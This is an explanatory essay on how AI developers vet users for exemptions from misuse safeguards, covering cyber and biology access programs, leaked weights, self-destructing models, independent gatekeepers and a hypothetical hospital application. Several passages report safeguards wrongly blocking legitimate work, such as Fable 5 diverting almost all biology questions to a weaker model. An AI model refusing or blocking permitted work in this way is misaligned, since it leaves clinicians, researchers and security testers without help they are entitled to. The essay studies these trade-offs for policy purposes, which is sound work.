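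Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give a business registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

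Applicants who are refused can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but the program page doesn't mention any review of the original decision. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users. In a September 2026 email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) offered these users a form for reporting suspected false positives and said its staff would review the specific block.

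OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals also need a paid plan and must sign in with a physical security key.

Daybreak gives rejected individuals little help. According to its troubleshooting page, OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The page also says that OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. OpenAI apologised, but the affected users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

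Users have complained on OpenAI's forum about failed verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a corporate security researcher reports that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI rejected them even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user reports losing access when a paid plan lapsed and being unable to pass verification again after buying a new one. These are unverified individual reports, so they don't show how common such problems are.

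### Hosted programs for biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would cause many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. An August update cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. The update helped with everyday health questions and clinical tasks, but virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Researchers can now apply for fuller access through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

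OpenAI's scheme is a closer model for a hospital, because its approved uses include clinical and public-health work. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms include controls against insider misuse, such as regular access reviews and a named person responsible for monitoring access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if someone using its access breaks the terms.

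There are few figures on how often these safeguards wrongly stop legitimate users. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* pointed out that this doesn't give the false-positive rate, and the company did not immediately respond when asked to quantify refusals. The average also included users who never asked about biology, so it could stay low even if biologists found the model almost unusable. Neither this figure nor the 85 per cent reduction counts rejected applicants, the number a hospital considering an exemption scheme would most want to know.

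### What changes when the user has the weights

Henderson and colleagues note that letting only vetted users download a model's weights is attractive because the developer vets each user once and doesn't have to run a service. Meta released its first Llama model this way in 2023, giving the weights only to applicants who had passed a check and signed restrictive terms. The weights soon leaked onto BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Hugging Face, and Meta's access controls no longer had any effect.

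The leak is part of the argument for self-destructing models. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should expect weights to become public eventually, and so should make them as harmless as possible. Exempting vetted users by sending them undefended copies brings back the problem the defense was supposed to solve.

Hosted programs can afford to approve more people because they can correct mistakes. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes monitoring that can temporarily limit a user's access to a model while the company reviews suspicious activity. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an applicant will misuse the model, B the benefit of admitting a legitimate applicant, H the harm from unlimited misuse, and f the share of that harm that occurs before someone stops it. Admitting the applicant is worthwhile if:

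(1 − p) × B > p × f × H, or p < B ÷ (B + fH)

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 10,000 times B and that monitoring stops misuse after 1 per cent of the harm. The gatekeeper can then admit anyone with less than about a 1 in 100 chance of misusing the model. With downloaded weights, nothing stops the misuse, so f is 1 and the limit falls to about 1 in 10,000. A gatekeeper could rarely be that sure about a stranger, even an honest one.

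The difference is smaller when a single answer can do most of the damage, because monitoring may come too late. If misusers can switch to an equally capable undefended model, admitting the wrong person does little extra harm, and strict vetting mostly burdens honest applicants.

### Which checks still work

An identity check establishes who is applying, but not what they will do later. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) adapts a system from banking for use in biology. Financial firms verify customers and then watch their transactions for signs of money laundering. The paper argues that both steps are needed, because identity checks alone miss gradual misuse and monitoring alone can't establish who was responsible. A developer who hands over model weights can check the recipient's identity but can't monitor how the weights are used afterward.

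Institutional sponsorship could replace some of the lost monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* relies on research institutions to vouch for their scientists, because these institutions already vet staff through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. A university or hospital can also monitor how its staff use the model on its own computers after the developer no longer can. How well this works depends on whether the institution checks, and a biosafety committee that is good at inspecting laboratories may not know how to read a training log.

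In a project review, reviewers check whether the proposed training makes sense for the applicant. Anthropic does something similar when it requires a separate approval for each security service or product that a firm offers its customers. For a self-destruction model, reviewers could examine the data, settings and purpose of each training run. But once a hospital has an undefended copy, no technical barrier prevents an employee from later training it on different data. Project review is therefore much more effective if the training runs on a computer that the reviewer controls.

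Unlike monitoring, licence agreements apply wherever the weights go, but they can't stop anyone. Henderson and colleagues argue that licences fail against malicious users because some live in countries that won't enforce them, others are hard to identify, and the developer may be unable to pay for monitoring and lawsuits. But hospitals and companies have money and reputations to lose, so a licence could deter them from carelessly publishing an undefended medical model. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule would be less useful here, because the developer couldn't reverse a leak after learning of it.

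Watermarking each user's copy would make a licence easier to enforce, because a leaked copy could be traced to the institution that received it. If an intruder stole the weights from a hospital, however, the watermark would identify only the hospital. Two users who compared their copies might also be able to find and remove the marks.

For an undefended checkpoint that leaves the developer's computers, the best combination is probably institutional sponsorship, a licence and a traceable copy. This would discourage careless leaks by reputable institutions but do much less to stop a determined insider. It would also exclude many legitimate users who have no institution to sponsor them.

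### Who gets left out

Independent researchers already have fewer options than companies. Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access, so a freelance researcher who develops exploits for authorized tests can't get the tier meant for that work. A reasonable argument for this limit is that an individual has no colleagues to notice misuse and no security department to protect an account. But many people who find and report software flaws work alone, and a scheme for downloaded weights would probably treat them even more strictly.

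Small clinics are institutions, but they may lack the administration these schemes expect. OpenAI's biology terms give an example of a control against insiders, separation of duties, which means that no one person holds all the powers needed to misuse the system. A clinic with one part-time technician can't divide those powers. It could apply through a larger hospital or a regional health authority, if one were willing to take responsibility for how the clinic used the model.

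Nationality and location matter too. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a biology model whose academic plan is open only to laboratories at US universities. Anthropic has been more international in some respects. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But when the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced it was restoring access for a set of US organisations.

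Under restrictions like these, a hospital in an excluded country could download the defended weights as easily as anyone else and would face the same risk of ruining a toxicology fine-tuning run, but it couldn't get the exemption. A developer that advertises a model as open to the world would then be offering reliable fine-tuning only in some countries.

The developer may have a reason to keep auditors out, because their findings could delay a release or embarrass the company. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access whenever it considers this necessary for the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". An auditor about to publish an unfavourable result could reasonably worry about such a clause, even if it is intended for ordinary emergencies. If the developer alone decides who may test the undefended checkpoint, readers of an audit can't tell whether more critical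 applicants were turned away.

### An independent gatekeeper

These conflicts of interest are the main reason to let an outside body decide. It could admit auditors whom the developer would prefer to avoid, give written reasons for its decisions and hear appeals. It could also publish how many applicants it refused from each field and country. One application could cover several developers' models, which would spare users the kind of inconsistency the corporate security researcher reported.

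Developers already rely on outsiders for part of the verification. Anthropic accepts professional certifications and accreditations as evidence, and it involves the US government in its highest tier. But Anthropic still runs the program, so neither arrangement gives a rejected applicant someone independent to appeal to.

An outside gatekeeper, like a developer, would have reason to refuse applicants it was unsure about, because the public would blame it for a leaked model but few people would hear about a clinic it had wrongly refused. If developers paid for the gatekeeper, its independence would be questionable. If a government ran it, foreign hospitals might find it harder to get approved, and the government might use access as a bargaining tool.

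A more practical objection is that if the gatekeeper held undefended models from several developers, a single break-in could expose them all. The gatekeeper could instead decide who qualifies without holding any weights, while each developer ran the approved training on its own computers. The developer could suspend a run in an emergency, but the gatekeeper would have to confirm the suspension within a few days.

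This division wouldn't remove all of the developer's influence, since the developer would still control the machines and could make them slow or inconvenient. It would also need legal agreements about who pays if an approved user causes harm. But it deals with the auditor's problem better than a developer's promise to be fair, and it creates fewer copies of the weights than sending them to every approved user.

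### Copyright exemptions and safe harbors

Another way to make exceptions is to exempt a purpose instead of approving each person, as US copyright law does. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One exemption allows good-faith security research on software, and researchers don't have to apply to use it. If they are accused of breaking the law, they have to show that their work met the exemption's conditions.

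In October 2024, the Librarian renewed that exemption but refused to create one for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't solve the researchers' difficulties, which came largely from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts. Both decisions apply until October 2027.

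The same reasoning applies even more strongly to self-destruction defenses, because an exemption might protect an auditor from a lawsuit but wouldn't prevent the model from collapsing. Section 1201 probably doesn't cover such a defense anyway, since anyone can already read and run the weights. A defense that hides abilities behind a secret key would be more like a traditional lock.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader safe harbor for people who test AI systems. They asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, as long as the researchers followed rules for disclosing what they found. This would remove some of the obstacles that the Copyright Office had identified, but only if companies volunteered. For a self-destruction model, the developer would also have to promise to let the auditor train the undefended checkpoint, because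 the defense would otherwise make the auditor's test uninformative.

### An illustration: a hospital group applies

In a hypothetical scheme, a group of six hospitals wants to adapt an open-weight model to answer doctors' questions about poisoning. The developer publishes only the defended weights and keeps the undefended checkpoint on its own computers. An independent health-research body decides who may train that checkpoint.

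1. **Showing the need.** The group first trains the released model on its toxicology notes, and general ability falls from 60 to 41 per cent. With the same settings and a similar amount of administrative text, it falls only to 58. This doesn't prove that the defense caused the damage, but it is enough to justify an application.

2. **Checking the applicant.** The gatekeeper confirms the group's registration from public records. The group names eight people who will use the system, a senior doctor responsible for the project and a security officer who will monitor access. It also supplies its ethics approval. This stage takes five working days.

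3. **Reviewing the project.** The group removes identifying details from its 40,000 notes. A toxicologist and a biosecurity specialist then read 400 chosen at random, looking for instructions for making a poison. If they find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of the notes, or 300, contain any. An automated search for suspicious terms helps to look for the rest.

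4. **Deciding and appealing.** The gatekeeper approves the project for six months and 20 training runs, using only the reviewed data. If it had refused, it would have given written reasons. A panel of people who had no part in the first decision would then have heard an appeal within ten working days.

5. **Training the model.** The developer runs the training on the undefended checkpoint, then adds the self-destruction defense to the result. The hospitals compare the model before and after this last step, using separate tests for doses and rare diagnoses. If the defense hasn't damaged those skills, they receive the defended version and run it on their own machines. The developer also repeats the original run on both checkpoints, and the gatekeeper publishes whether the group had found a false positive.

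6. **Renewing access.** After six months, the approval expires. The group can ask for an extension to train on newer notes, and the gatekeeper reviews only the new data and any changes in staff.

7. **Revoking access.** Suppose that in the fifth month someone uses a doctor's account to submit papers on making nerve agents. The developer suspends the account at once, and the gatekeeper hears from the hospitals within two working days. If an intruder had stolen the password, the group could return after fixing its security. If an employee had deliberately misused the account and managers had ignored warnings, the gatekeeper would end the approval.

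The hospitals could keep using the defended model they had already received. Withdrawing it suddenly might disrupt patient care, and nobody could delete it remotely. But they could no longer train the undefended checkpoint, because it had never left the developer's computers.

Hospitals that can't send out even anonymised notes would need an undefended copy of the model on their own machines. For them, the seventh step would consist only of a letter asking them to delete it.
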